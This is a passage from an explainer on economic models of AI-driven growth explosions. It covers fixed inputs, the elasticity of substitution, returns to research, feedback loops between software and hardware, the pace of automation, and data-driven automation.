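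Using a coarser model with 71 sectors, djbinder calculates the fastest transition that keeps consumption at today's level. Machinery and metals double within months because the economy makes little of them now. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the important sectors because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital to expand. The table shows how long they take to grow, before allowing for construction delays.

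| Utilities' output | At current hours | Around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Quadruples | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Reaches eight times today's level | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

At current hours, utilities' growth averages 16 percent a year during the first doubling, 36 percent during the second and 46 percent during the third. It then approaches this model's maximum of 53 percent. Growth accelerates for most of a decade as the economy changes its mix of sectors, even though the machines never improve.

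Keeping consumption fixed helps find the fastest path but makes a poor forecast. With plants running around the clock, investment would approach 90 percent of output by the fourth year, while people would consume no more than before. As djbinder acknowledges, no real economy would hold consumption down for that long. If people instead invest up to half of output and new capital takes six months to come into use, utilities take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 to double again. If they invest at most 30 percent and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

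The transition can happen even if only part of the country participates. In a simpler calculation, investors put a constant amount each year into a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests all its output. If that amount is 13 percent of today's GDP, total output doubles in about five years. If it is 0.1 percent, doubling still takes only about twelve years, because the automated sector's own growth soon contributes far more than the outside money.

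These results support djbinder's claim that economists who expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. They don't show whether or when full automation will happen. The model assumes that capable robots exist and that investors trust them enough to build whole industries around them.

### Inputs that machines cannot make

Machines can build power plants and chip factories but cannot make more land, and some work may still need people. How such a fixed input affects growth depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between that input and everything else.

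Korinek and Suh study the case where σ is 1. Output is then

Y = A·K^α·M^(1−α)

where M is the fixed input and 1 − α is its cost share. As machines accumulate, each has less of M to work with and earns less. People stop adding machines once the return no longer compensates them for wear and for waiting, and growth ends unless technology improves.

A fixed input prevents permanent growth, but output can still rise enormously before growth stops. Suppose the fixed input has a cost share of 10 percent, as in one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, and machines initially return 45 percent a year. With their values for wear and impatience, investment stops when the return falls to 14 percent. By then the capital stock has grown about 118,000-fold and output about 37,000-fold.

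If technology keeps improving, output eventually grows at a constant rate of g_A/(1 − α), where g_A is the growth rate of technology, A. Trammell and Korinek estimate that natural resources account for at most about 5 percent of costs today. At that share, full automation would raise α from about one third to 0.95. With technical progress of 1 percent a year, long-run growth would then be 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent before automation.

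When σ is below 1, the limit can be much tighter. If machines become unlimited, Jones and Tonetti's fixed-input formula limits the rise in output to a factor of

(1/c)^(σ/(1−σ))

where c is the fixed input's initial cost share.

| Fixed input | Initial cost share | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural resources | 5% | 3.6 | 20 | 160,000 |
| A few essential human tasks | 10% | 2.7 | 10 | 10,000 |
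| All human labour | 67% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 5.1 |

The rows for human work assume that nobody moves into it from other jobs. Such moves would raise the ceiling. Even so, essential human work is a much tighter constraint today than natural resources, because labour receives a much larger share of total income.

According to Trammell and Korinek, estimates of σ, which measures how easily other inputs replace energy and natural resources, are often well below 1 over short periods but considerably higher over longer ones. They suggest that the resource share has stayed low because people kept getting more out of each unit. If σ stays below 1, output eventually grows only as fast as this efficiency improves. Trammell and Korinek doubt that a hard limit will bind in the foreseeable future, partly because people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth.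 Any economy that can build enough equipment could capture most of that sunlight.

Human labour might remain essential only for some consumer goods. Machines could then build machines without people, while a hospital would still need nurses. Suppose the stock of machines grows by 30 percent a year and machines account for a third of the cost of consumer goods. If σ is 1, consumption grows by 10 percent a year. If σ is below 1, consumption growth is still limited by how quickly nurses and other essential workers become more productive.

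### What makes the growth rate keep rising

Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would sharply raise growth even if research still depended on people. But as with their self-copying robots, growth keeps accelerating only if A keeps rising.

At the usual pace of technical progress, this acceleration would be slow compared with the initial jump. Suppose full automation has raised growth to 18 percent, as in Korinek and Suh's simulation. Suppose also that people keep investing 56 percent of output and that A starts to rise by 2 percent a year. The result is a Type I explosion in which growth reaches 24 percent after ten years and 46 percent after 35, when A has doubled, and exceeds 100 percent after 70.

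Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how people trade present for future consumption, the investment share cannot fall fast enough to prevent the acceleration, even if people invest a smaller share of their wealth as they grow richer. A fixed input with σ at 1 would still prevent the acceleration.

So far A has risen at a steady rate, regardless of the economy's size. Hyperbolic growth requires A to rise faster as output grows, for example because machines also do the research.

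## When automated research in one sector speeds up research in others

If machines do research, a richer economy can afford more of it, so technology can improve faster as output grows. But each discovery may also make the next one harder to find. Davidson and colleagues work out which effect is stronger when progress in each of several fields speeds up research in the others. Their model extends a simpler one with a single technology.

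### One technology

The usual equation for research on one technology comes from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

where A is the level of technology, I is research effort and θ sets the general speed. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research at a given moment, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work.

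Suppose β and λ are both 1. If technology doubles while effort stays constant, the growth rate halves, so effort has to double each time technology does to keep growth steady. More generally, if effort grows at a constant rate, technology eventually grows at r times that rate, where r = λ/β. Economists call r the returns to research.

Suppose AI software does all the software research, and software that is twice as efficient does twice as much of it on the same computers. Research effort is then proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes θ·A^(λ−β). This is the equation dy/dt = k·y^(1+e) with e = λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if r is above 1, exponential if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1.

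Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that even fully automated research can slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough. A machine able to design better machines therefore wouldn't necessarily start an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that it "unquestionably" would.

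### Two technologies that help each other

AI research depends on hardware as well as software. Faster chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips. Leaving out the constants,

growth rate of software = S^(−β_S) · H^b

growth rate of hardware = H^(−β_H) · S^c

Here b is the percentage by which software research speeds up when hardware improves by 1 percent, and c is the percentage by which hardware research speeds up when software improves by 1 percent. Automation raises both numbers because better chips and better software then also increase the number of AI researchers.

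Both growth rates stay constant only if β_S·g_S = b·g_H and β_H·g_H = c·g_S. Multiplying the two equations gives b·c = β_S·β_H. Growth therefore explodes if the product of the spillovers, b·c, exceeds the product of the diminishing returns, β_S·β_H.

Let β_S be 1 and β_H be 0.2, so their product is 0.2. If b and c are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is less than 0.2, and growth fades. If b is 0.6 and c is 0.8, their product is 0.48 and growth explodes, although neither technology could sustain its own growth without the other. As with the lathes and presses, a strong spillover in one direction can make up for a weak one in the other, unless the weak one is zero, in which case there is no loop.

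### Many technologies and the largest eigenvalue

With more than two technologies there are many loops, and some pass through several fields. Economists put all the links into a matrix. Each entry gives the percentage by which this year's additions to one technology rise when another technology is 1 percent better. This is the matrix for the example in which growth fades:

| Additions to | Software 1 percent better | Hardware 1 percent better |
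|---|---|---|
| Software | 0 | 0.3 |
| Hardware | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The entries for a technology's effect on itself are 1 − β because the growth rate is the year's additions divided by the existing level. If hardware is 1 percent better and its growth rate is 0.2 percent lower, the year's additions are 0.8 percent larger.

Suppose software becomes 1 percent better and hardware 3 percent better. Additions to software rise by 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 percent. Additions to hardware rise by 0.3 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.7 percent. In both cases, additions rise 0.9 times as much as the technology itself, so both growth rates fall slightly.

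A matrix of this kind has one mix of improvements for which each technology's additions rise by the same multiple of its own improvement. That multiple is the largest eigenvalue, here 0.9. In the example with larger spillovers, the mix is a 1 percent improvement in software and a 2 percent improvement in hardware. Additions then rise by 1.2 and 2.4 percent, so the largest eigenvalue is 1.2 and each improvement leads to a proportionally bigger one.

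Davidson and colleagues show that this holds for any number of technologies. If the largest eigenvalue is below 1, growth fades unless something outside the loop, such as the number of human researchers, keeps growing. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is above 1, growth is explosive. Strengthening any link in a connected network raises the eigenvalue, so many modest spillovers can together make growth explosive.

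### A network that rules out explosions

Liu and Ma (2024), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, also model fields of research that build on one another. They assume that the spillovers each field receives, including those from its own past discoveries, add up to exactly 1. If knowledge increases by 1 percent in every field, research output also rises by 1 percent, and growth rates don't change. This assumption makes the largest eigenvalue 1, which they say implies "sustained and nonexplosive growth".

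The assumption suits their question, which is how a country should divide a fixed number of scientists among fields. Suppose chip research gets 90 percent of its spillovers from chips and 10 percent from cameras, while camera research gets half from each. Long-run growth is then fastest if five sixths of the scientists work on chips, even if consumers spend most of their money on cameras.

In this model, machines do no research and higher output doesn't fund more scientists. If the spillovers added up to more than 1, growth would keep accelerating without becoming infinite in finite time (a Type I explosion), because the growth rate depends on the logarithm of knowledge. The model's steady growth is therefore not evidence against Davidson and colleagues.

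Liu and Ma's data support the idea that research in one field helps others. They trace citations among more than 36 million patents and find that computing, semiconductors and medical science are among the most central of 131 technology classes. To separate spillovers from trends that affect related fields at the same time, they use tax changes that made research cheaper in some sectors than in others. Innovation in a field responded to earlier innovation in the fields it cites, but not to innovation in the fields that cite it. A country's citation network is only weakly correlated with its network of purchases between sectors, so a sector can be important for research even if it is a minor supplier.

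### Output that pays for research

Higher output can also speed up research by funding it. Without automation, this economic loop is weak. Extra money can't quickly produce more scientists, and if a third of income goes to the owners of machines and buildings, reinvesting a 1 percent gain in output raises output by only another 0.33 percent in the next round.

Automation strengthens the loop because the money can buy AI workers. If AI does a fifth of the work people now do to produce goods, each round returns 0.47 percent instead of 0.33 percent. If AI does all of that work, each round returns the full 1 percent.

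Cunningham and colleagues note that the same loop can operate inside one company. Better AI brings in more revenue, which the company can use to buy more chips and data for the next model. This can speed up AI progress long before AI has much effect on GDP. But investors have provided much of the money AI laboratories have spent so far, which means the loop depends partly on what investors expect.

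### Adding up the loops

To combine the loops, let the number of AI workers be

N = chips × hardware quality × software efficiency

and let the economy's output be

Y = A · K^α · (N^fY · L^(1−fY))^(1−α)

where A is general technology, K is machines and buildings, L is a fixed number of people and α is capital's share of income. AI does a fraction fY of the tasks in producing goods. It also does fractions fS, fH and fA of the tasks in software research, hardware research and all other research. The economy invests a constant share of output, so both K and the number of chips grow in line with Y.

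For each use of AI workers, the table shows how much a 1 percent increase in their number eventually adds to that number.

| Use of AI workers | What improves | Further rise in AI workers, in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Producing goods | Output, which buys chips | fY |
| Software research | Software efficiency | fS·rS |
| Hardware research | Hardware quality | fH·rH |
| Other research | General technology, which raises output | fA·rA/(1−α) |

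The two research rows in the middle follow from the definition of r. For example, an extra 1 percent of AI workers adds fH percent to hardware research effort, which eventually improves hardware by fH·rH percent. In goods production, the AI workers first raise output by (1−α)·fY percent. Reinvestment then multiplies this gain by 1/(1−α), so the total gain is fY percent. Other research raises A by fA·rA percent, and reinvestment also multiplies that gain by 1/(1−α).

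Growth is explosive if the total return is more than the original 1 percent:

fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1−α) > 1

If AI does all the work of producing goods but none of the research, the sum is exactly 1, as in the economy of self-copying robots, which grows at a constant rate. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the condition in terms of money, saying that every dollar spent on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

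### The thresholds

Davidson and colleagues set r at about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for the rest of the economy. The hardware figure is high because the density of computer chips grew by about 35 percent a year while research effort grew by about 7 percent, a ratio of 5. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That suggests steeply diminishing returns, but density doubled about every two years over that period, so it rose roughly two-million-fold. In the economy as a whole, research effort has to grow by about 3.1 percent for each 1 percent of productivity growth, which gives an r of about 0.32.

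Cunningham and colleagues also arrive at an r of 1 for software. They estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms and the inputs to AI research have both been tripling every year.

With these values, growth becomes explosive once AI does the following share of tasks:

| What AI automates | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|
| All production and research equally | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
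| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software research only | About 100% |

With α at one third, the four terms in the condition have weights of 1, 1, 5 and 0.48, which add up to 7.48, and 1/7.48 is 13 percent. Hardware research has the weight of 5, two thirds of the total. Davidson and colleagues write in their column that automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in goods production. The condition above implies that the effect is five times as large as in goods production, and about ten times as large as in research outside software and hardware.

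Automation below the threshold still raises growth substantially, and the effect increases quickly as automation nears the threshold. Davidson and colleagues find that when population grows steadily, automating 8 percent of tasks everywhere would double the economy's constant long-run growth rate. In the simplified version used here, a little over 7 percent is enough to double it. Automating 5 percent multiplies long-run growth by 1.5, 10 percent by 3.6 and 12 percent by 8.6.

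The threshold of 13 percent of tasks is harder to reach than it sounds. The model assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1, so each task's share of spending is fixed. AI would therefore have to earn 13 percent of what now goes to labour, or about 9 percent of GDP, however cheap it became. In the United States, computers and related equipment earn about 3 percent of business income. Counting the tasks that AI could do would not show whether the economy had reached the threshold.

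### How well economists know the returns to research

The thresholds depend on values of r that are hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues estimate r for several kinds of software from how efficiency and research effort have changed over time. The next table gives their 90 percent intervals and 1/r, the share of the research AI would have to do for a software loop to become explosive by itself.

| Field | r | Share needed at lowest r | Share needed at highest r |
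|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82–2.42 | Over 100% | 41% |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 0.46–3.67 | Over 100% | 27% |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 1.28–6.90 | 78% | 14% |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimization) | 0.25–3.10 | Over 100% | 32% |

Three of the four intervals include values at which even full automation would not be enough. For the chess program Stockfish, the estimate is about 0.83, but the evidence that research effort mattered at all is weak.

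Chess shows why such estimates are difficult. One could count only the people who work on leading chess programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow count can grow much faster than the broad one, which makes r look lower. Stockfish's efficiency also jumped in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. Researchers outside computer chess had done much of the work behind that jump, so an estimate that counts only chess programmers would overstate their contribution.

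The same problem could affect the hardware figure. If better design software contributed to past progress in chips, an r of 5 overstates the contribution of chip researchers. In addition, Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing spending by researchers' wages, and some of that spending pays for laboratories and equipment that AI workers would not replace.

For AI software, the missing input is computing power. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) considers a case in which computing power for experiments accounts for about two thirds of research effort. Automating the researchers then affects only the remaining third, which cuts the effective returns about threefold, to below 1. Some better algorithms may also help only in larger training runs. If so, software progress would slow once laboratories stopped adding computing power,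 as Cunningham and colleagues explain.

The general threshold is much more sensitive to the hardware estimate than to the software one. This table shows the share of all tasks that AI would have to do.

| r for hardware | r for software = 1 | r for software = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 15% |
| 2.5 | 20% | 23% |
| 1 | 29% | 36% |

When σ is 1, plausible errors in r change how much automation an explosion requires, but the required shares are still far below 100 percent.

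Forethought, where Davidson works, had earlier published rough odds that each loop would by itself sustain accelerating AI progress once AI research is automated. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. An r of 5 would put fully automated chip research far above the threshold, so odds of only 65 percent imply serious doubt that past returns are a reliable guide.

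### A singularity within six years

We can tell from the condition whether growth eventually explodes, but not when. Davidson and colleagues get their figure of six years from a simulation in which AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of tasks in every other sector. The simulation is based on recent trends in AI progress.

In the condition, fully automated software research contributes 1, which alone puts the economy on the threshold of 1. The 5 percent automation elsewhere adds 0.32, of which hardware research provides 0.25. The total of 1.32 is well above the threshold, but it depends heavily on software's returns, r. If that r is below about 0.68, the total is less than 1 and there is no explosion. With the adjustment for computing power described by Ho and Whitfill, the total would be only about 0.66. Software's returns have little effect on the 13 percent threshold.

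The date is so early partly because AI technology already improves so quickly. In the hyperbolic equation, output or technology reaches infinity after 1/(e·g) years, where g is its initial growth rate and e is the strength of the feedback. Software whose efficiency is initially tripling every year has a continuously compounded growth rate of 110 percent. If e is 0.1, its efficiency would reach infinity after nine years, while an economy that starts at 3 percent growth would take 333 years. If e were only 0.01, even the software would take 91 years. Davidson and colleagues also caution that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach its singularity.

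They describe the simulation as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and their results as statements about what is possible. They say an explosion could be slowed or prevented by tasks that only people can do, physical limits on building computers, and the time it takes to automate new tasks. Ord proved that a fixed delay in each round of feedback would also rule out an actual infinity.

### How strong the software loop was by mid-2026

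Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the software loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

1. the returns to software research, which they set at 1;
2. the gain in capability from more efficient algorithms, about 0.065 index points for each 1 percent;
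3. the gain in research effort from each index point.

For progress to accelerate without more people or computing power, the product has to exceed 1, which requires each index point to raise research effort by about 15 percent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

The best available estimate is that each one-point rise in a model's score makes engineers about 9 percent more productive. When Anthropic released its coding agent in early 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model of early 2025, so the fourfold gain works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded. Meeting the condition would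 have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and they expect the value of each point to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The loop could therefore be considerably stronger at the end of the period than it was on average.

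The calculation also leaves out hardware research and the economic loop. A gain of 9 percent per point gives the software loop a strength of just under 0.6. Under the condition from Davidson and colleagues, automating about 8 percent of hardware research would supply the remaining 0.4. By that measure, the threshold was close in 2026, if σ is 1 and past returns to chip research continue.

### Why leverage differs from being a bottleneck

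Automating hardware research has the largest effect in this model because past research on chips was so productive, but bottlenecks are usually sectors where progress has been slow. Automating chip design may therefore do more than anything else to start an explosion in technology while doing little to relieve a hospital's shortage of nurses.

An extreme case shows how the model avoids this problem. Suppose AI does a quarter of hardware research and nothing else. The sum is 1.25, so the number of AI workers explodes. But these workers only design better chips, which run more AI chip designers, so the output of goods stays on its old path. If AI also does 1 percent of the work in producing goods, output becomes infinite too, because σ is 1. If σ were 0.3, unlimited AI labour in 1 percent of the economy's work would raise output by only about 1.4 percent, even if the people it replaced moved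 to other jobs.

The baseline model therefore contains no bottlenecks, either in producing goods or in research. Cunningham and colleagues give an example of a bottleneck inside software research. Suppose training an AI model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Making that process a hundred times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by just under half, and further improvements save almost nothing. AI progress would speed up for a while and then stall.

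When σ is below 1, the loop similarly weakens as the number of AI workers grows. Suppose AI does tasks that account for 20 percent of spending on hardware research, just enough to reach the threshold. If σ is 0.5 and the number of AI workers rises 100-fold while the human staff stays the same, AI's share falls to about 0.25 percent, and hardware's contribution to the sum drops from 1 to about 0.01. Davidson and colleagues call this endogenous dampening and consider such bottlenecks important. To keep the loop going, AI would have to take over new tasks quickly enough to offset the falling value of the ones it already does.

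## How fast the remaining work must be automated

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, a growth explosion can continue only while AI keeps automating more tasks. How quickly it must do so depends on σ.

### Why a fixed share of tasks is not enough

Suppose AI does 95 percent of research tasks, can never do the other 5 percent, and σ is 0.5. The human-bottleneck bound then limits research effort to at most 1/0.05² = 400 times what the human staff could do alone, even with unlimited AI workers. Once effort nears that limit, better technology no longer increases it, so the feedback stops. Progress then slows because ideas keep getting harder to find.

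This is true for any value of r, the returns to research, because effort has stopped rising. The exception is a field where ideas get easier to find as technology advances, but growth there would explode even without AI.

A fixed share of automated tasks rules out an explosion in the strict sense, but the surge before growth slows can still be enormous. If effort rises 400-fold and stays there, technology improves faster than it used to until it is 400^r times better. That is about 7 times better at an r of 0.32, which Davidson and colleagues use for most of the economy, and 400 times better at their value of 1 for software. At their value of 5 for chips, it would be ten trillion times better, though physical limits would presumably end the surge long before then.

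The need for human work in making goods is less of an obstacle if machines do all the research and their discoveries make people more productive too. If the discoveries improve only machines, the same ceiling still applies to the output of goods.

### What a constant automation rate adds to growth

The automation rate, x, is the fraction of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. If people do half of all tasks and x is 2 percent, machines take over 1 percent of all tasks that year.

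As long as the freed workers move to the remaining tasks, each further 1 percent of people's tasks that machines take over raises labour productivity by 1/(1 − σ) percent, so

g = g_L + x/(1 − σ)

where g is growth in output per person and g_L is the rate at which people get better at their own tasks. Jones and Tonetti derive this formula for an economy in which labour's share of income is stable. If labour's share is falling, growth is lower than the formula implies.

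The table shows how much automation adds to annual growth.

| Automation rate x | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | Years for people's share of tasks to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2% | 69 |
| 2% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 4% | 35 |
| 5% | 5.6% | 7.1% | 10% | 14 |
| 10% | 11% | 14% | 20% | 7 |
| 20% | 22% | 29% | 40% | 3.5 |

Growth is constant when the automation rate, x, is constant, and accelerates only if x rises. With x at 5 percent, people still do 61 percent of their original tasks after ten years, 8 percent after fifty and less than 1 percent after a century. Machines take over fewer tasks each year, but growth doesn't slow because each remaining task has become a tighter bottleneck.

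If machines take over one percentage point of all tasks every year, x rises even though the pace of automation looks steady. It is 2 percent when people still do half of all tasks, 10 percent when they do a tenth, and 50 percent when they do a fiftieth. With σ at 0.5, automation's contribution to growth rises from 4 percent to 20 percent and then to 100 percent, as long as there are enough machines for the newly automated tasks. The same rise in x is why growth accelerated in the ten-sector economy, where machines took over one sector per decade.

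### How growth can stay steady while automation continues

Aghion and colleagues use this arithmetic to explain how automation could have continued for two centuries without growth accelerating. In their simulation, machines start with no tasks. Each year they take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, which makes labour 2 percent more effective. With σ at 0.5, that fraction would be 1 percent. Growth settles at a constant rate, and capital's share of income rises from zero to about a third and stays there. Labour still earns the rest even when people do almost none of the tasks, because the few tasks they do are scarce and everything else is cheap.

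The economy also has to build machines fast enough to do the newly automated tasks. In this model, with σ at 0.5, capital's share of income settles at the sum of the growth rate and the depreciation rate, divided by the share of output invested. With 2 percent growth, 5 percent depreciation and 20 percent investment, capital's share is 35 percent. It would reach 100 percent if automation were fast enough for 15 percent growth, which requires x to be 7.5 percent. Machines would then be the scarce input, and raising x further would add nothing to long-run growth.

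Automation is the only kind of progress in that simulation. In reality, machines also improve. Automation raises capital's share of income, while improvements in machines lower it. According to Jones and Tonetti, Benjamin Jones and X. Liu showed in 2024 that these two effects can balance, so growth can be steady even when automation is far from complete.

Suppose machines do half of all tasks, σ is 0.5 and x is 1 percent. Spreading the existing machines over 1 percent more tasks makes them 2 percent less effective as a group. If machines also improve by 2 percent a year, the two changes cancel out. Automation still makes labour 2 percent more effective, so the economy grows by 2 percent and income shares stay the same. Aghion and colleagues remark that such an exact balance at first seems unlikely in practice. In the full version of Benjamin Jones and Liu's model, the pace of automation results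 from innovation instead of being assumed.

Growth can accelerate, though, even when capital's share is stable. In another simulation by Aghion and colleagues, technology improves by 2 percent a year in every task, and automation is just fast enough to keep capital's share constant for 150 years. Growth accelerates throughout. If capital grows as fast as output, growth is 2/(1 − β) percent, where β is the fraction of tasks that machines do. It is 2.5 percent when machines do a fifth of the tasks and 4 percent when they do half. With σ at 0.5, x must rise from 0.25 to 1 percent over the 150 years to keep capital's share constant, and this rise accelerates growth.

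The same arithmetic applies to research. If σ is 0.5 and machines take over 1 percent of researchers' remaining tasks each year, a constant staff does as much research as one that grows by 2 percent a year. With an r of 0.32, technology would improve by 0.64 percent a year without any new researchers. Continually automating research can therefore replace population growth as a source of steady progress without causing explosive growth.

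### The speed an explosion requires

In an explosion, the number of AI workers grows ever faster, so a constant automation rate eventually falls behind that growth. Davidson and colleagues give a sufficient condition for automation to keep up.

Their explosion condition weights the returns from each use of AI workers by AI's share of the tasks, which equals its cost share only when σ is 1. When σ is below 1, the cost share is what counts, and it changes over time. Let N be the number of AI workers and L the number of people. If the AI workers are spread evenly over the automated tasks and people over the rest, then

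AI's cost share / people's cost share = (β/(1 − β))^(1/σ) · (N/L)^(−(1−σ)/σ)

Adding AI workers lowers AI's cost share, and automating more tasks raises it. The two effects cancel out if the ratio of non-automated to automated tasks, (1 − β)/β, falls in proportion to (N/L)^(−(1−σ)), where N is the number of AI workers and L is the number of people. To keep AI's cost share from falling, the ratio must therefore shrink at least (1 − σ) times as fast as N/L grows. If it does, and the sum of the returns starts above 1, the sum stays above 1 and growth keeps accelerating.

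At σ = 0.5, the ratio must fall by a factor of √2, or about 29 percent, each time the number of AI workers per person doubles. If people start with half the tasks, their share must fall to 41 percent after one doubling, 33 percent after two and 26 percent after three. The next table gives the largest share of tasks people can still be doing after larger increases.

| AI workers per person rise | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
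|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 38% | 41% | 47% |
| 10-fold | 17% | 24% | 39% |
| 100-fold | 3.8% | 9.1% | 28% |
| 10,000-fold | 0.16% | 1.0% | 14% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 0.006% | 0.1% | 5.9% |

At σ = 0.3, a hundredfold increase requires machines to do more than 96 percent of the tasks, which fits Jones's view that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. At σ = 0.8, the required share is much lower.

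The necessary pace is also far above any in the historical record. If AI workers per person doubled every year and σ were 0.5, machines would have to take over 17 percent of the remaining human tasks in the first year, and that rate would rise toward 29 percent a year as automation neared completion. By comparison, Jones and Tonetti start their simulation of the American economy with an automation rate of 1.7 percent a year.

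For technology to explode, automation has to be this fast only in the research fields that form the loop. It also has to be this fast in goods production if an abundance of AI workers is to make output explode as well. An economy that starts well above the threshold could automate more slowly than this for a while and still keep accelerating.

People can still do some tasks at any point before the explosion ends, but their share of the tasks must approach zero as the number of AI workers approaches infinity.

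### If people must always do some tasks

If machines can never do some of the tasks, the ratio eventually stops shrinking and the speed condition fails. Jones and Tonetti suggest tasks that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades, such as helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom.

Suppose such work makes up 5 percent of the economy and σ is 0.3. Unlimited machines in the other 95 percent would raise output 3.6-fold if nobody changed jobs, and 72-fold if everyone moved to the remaining tasks. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year. They chose this figure by introspection because the data suggest only that the rate is low.

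The faster automation goes, the sooner the tasks that are never automated slow growth. At an automation rate of 2 percent a year, people's share of tasks takes 69 years to fall from 20 percent to 5 percent, compared with less than five years at a rate of 30 percent. An economy with fast automation could therefore have a short, intense boom and then nearly stagnate at a much higher level of income.

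### Why faster growth speeds up automation

The speed condition doesn't explain what determines the automation rate. In the growth model of Jones and Tonetti, the tasks that people still do are the ones at which machines are worst relative to people. To take over another 1 percent of people's tasks, machines must become μ percent cheaper relative to people. They do so when technology improves machines faster than people, and when an economy accumulates more machines per worker, which raises wages relative to the cost of using a machine. In the long run, when capital's share of income is stable,

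x = (machines' annual improvement relative to people + growth of capital per worker)/μ

Suppose μ is 4, σ is 0.5, and machines improve by 3 percent a year while people don't improve at all. Growth then settles at 3 percent, with x at 1.5 percent. An extra percentage point of growth would raise x by a quarter of a point, which would add another half a point to growth. Each further round would add half as much as the one before, so the total gain is finite. Faster growth therefore speeds up automation, but this feedback alone cannot keep growth accelerating. Growth keeps accelerating only if machines improve faster and faster, for example because a richer economy funds more research.

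### Automation driven by data

Machines can also improve through use. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which all production generates data, such as call transcripts or recordings of people at work, and the data make machines better at the task being done. People who do a task by hand also generate data, which helps train the machines that replace them. Better machines take over more tasks and produce more, which generates more data.

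The model implies that complementarity can help automation spread. If a task's stock of data doubles, machines become 2^η times as productive at it, a gain of 41 percent when η is 0.5. Suppose one automated task has twice as much data as another. If σ is 0.5, the task with more data is done only 19 percent more, because the economy needs both. It therefore generates only 19 percent more new data, so its stock grows more slowly in percentage terms and the ratio between the two stocks shrinks. If σ is 3, buyers switch to the task with more data, which is done 2.8 times as much, and the ratio grows.

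Farboodi and colleagues prove that automation eventually becomes complete if σ is at most 1/η. When each extra piece of data adds less than the last, η is below 1, so any economy with σ below 1 meets this condition. If σ is above 1/η, automation can remain partial permanently, with capital concentrated in a few very productive tasks.

Complete automation in the long run doesn't guarantee fast growth. If the stock of machines is fixed, people's share of tasks falls according to a power law. If that share were 1/t in year t, for example, it would be 10 percent in year 10 and 1 percent in year 100. With diminishing returns to data, growth would fade even as automation approached 100 percent. People would keep some tasks for a long time because machines would still be too expensive to use for them.

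If the economy can build more machines, however, Farboodi and colleagues find that growth explodes in finite time, even when tasks are strong complements, returns to data diminish steeply and machines wear out quickly. Once machines do nearly everything, output depends on the number of machines and on the data that make them productive. Both grow with output, and data do not wear out. This is roughly the hyperbolic equation with e equal to η, so any η above zero is enough to make growth explode.

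Data from one task can also help with another. If chains of such spillovers connect all tasks, automation eventually becomes complete whatever the values of σ and η, but progress can be very uneven. Machines soon take over in a core of closely related sectors with plenty of data, and they generate still more data for one another. People continue to do most of the work in the rest of the economy. Automation reaches these other sectors later if little data flows out of the core, or if links within the core are so strong that machines are worth more there. An economy could therefore automate a few sectors extensively without relieving its bottlenecks much.

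Markets also direct data collection inefficiently in this model, because firms ignore how their data will help future production. When σ is no more than 1/η, a planner would initially move machines toward the tasks with the least data, accepting lower output for a while to automate the bottlenecks sooner.

These results depend on the assumption that enough data can make machines good at any task. If no amount of data could teach a machine to calm a frightened patient, automation would stop short of 100 percent and σ would again limit growth.

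### AI research needs capability and efficiency

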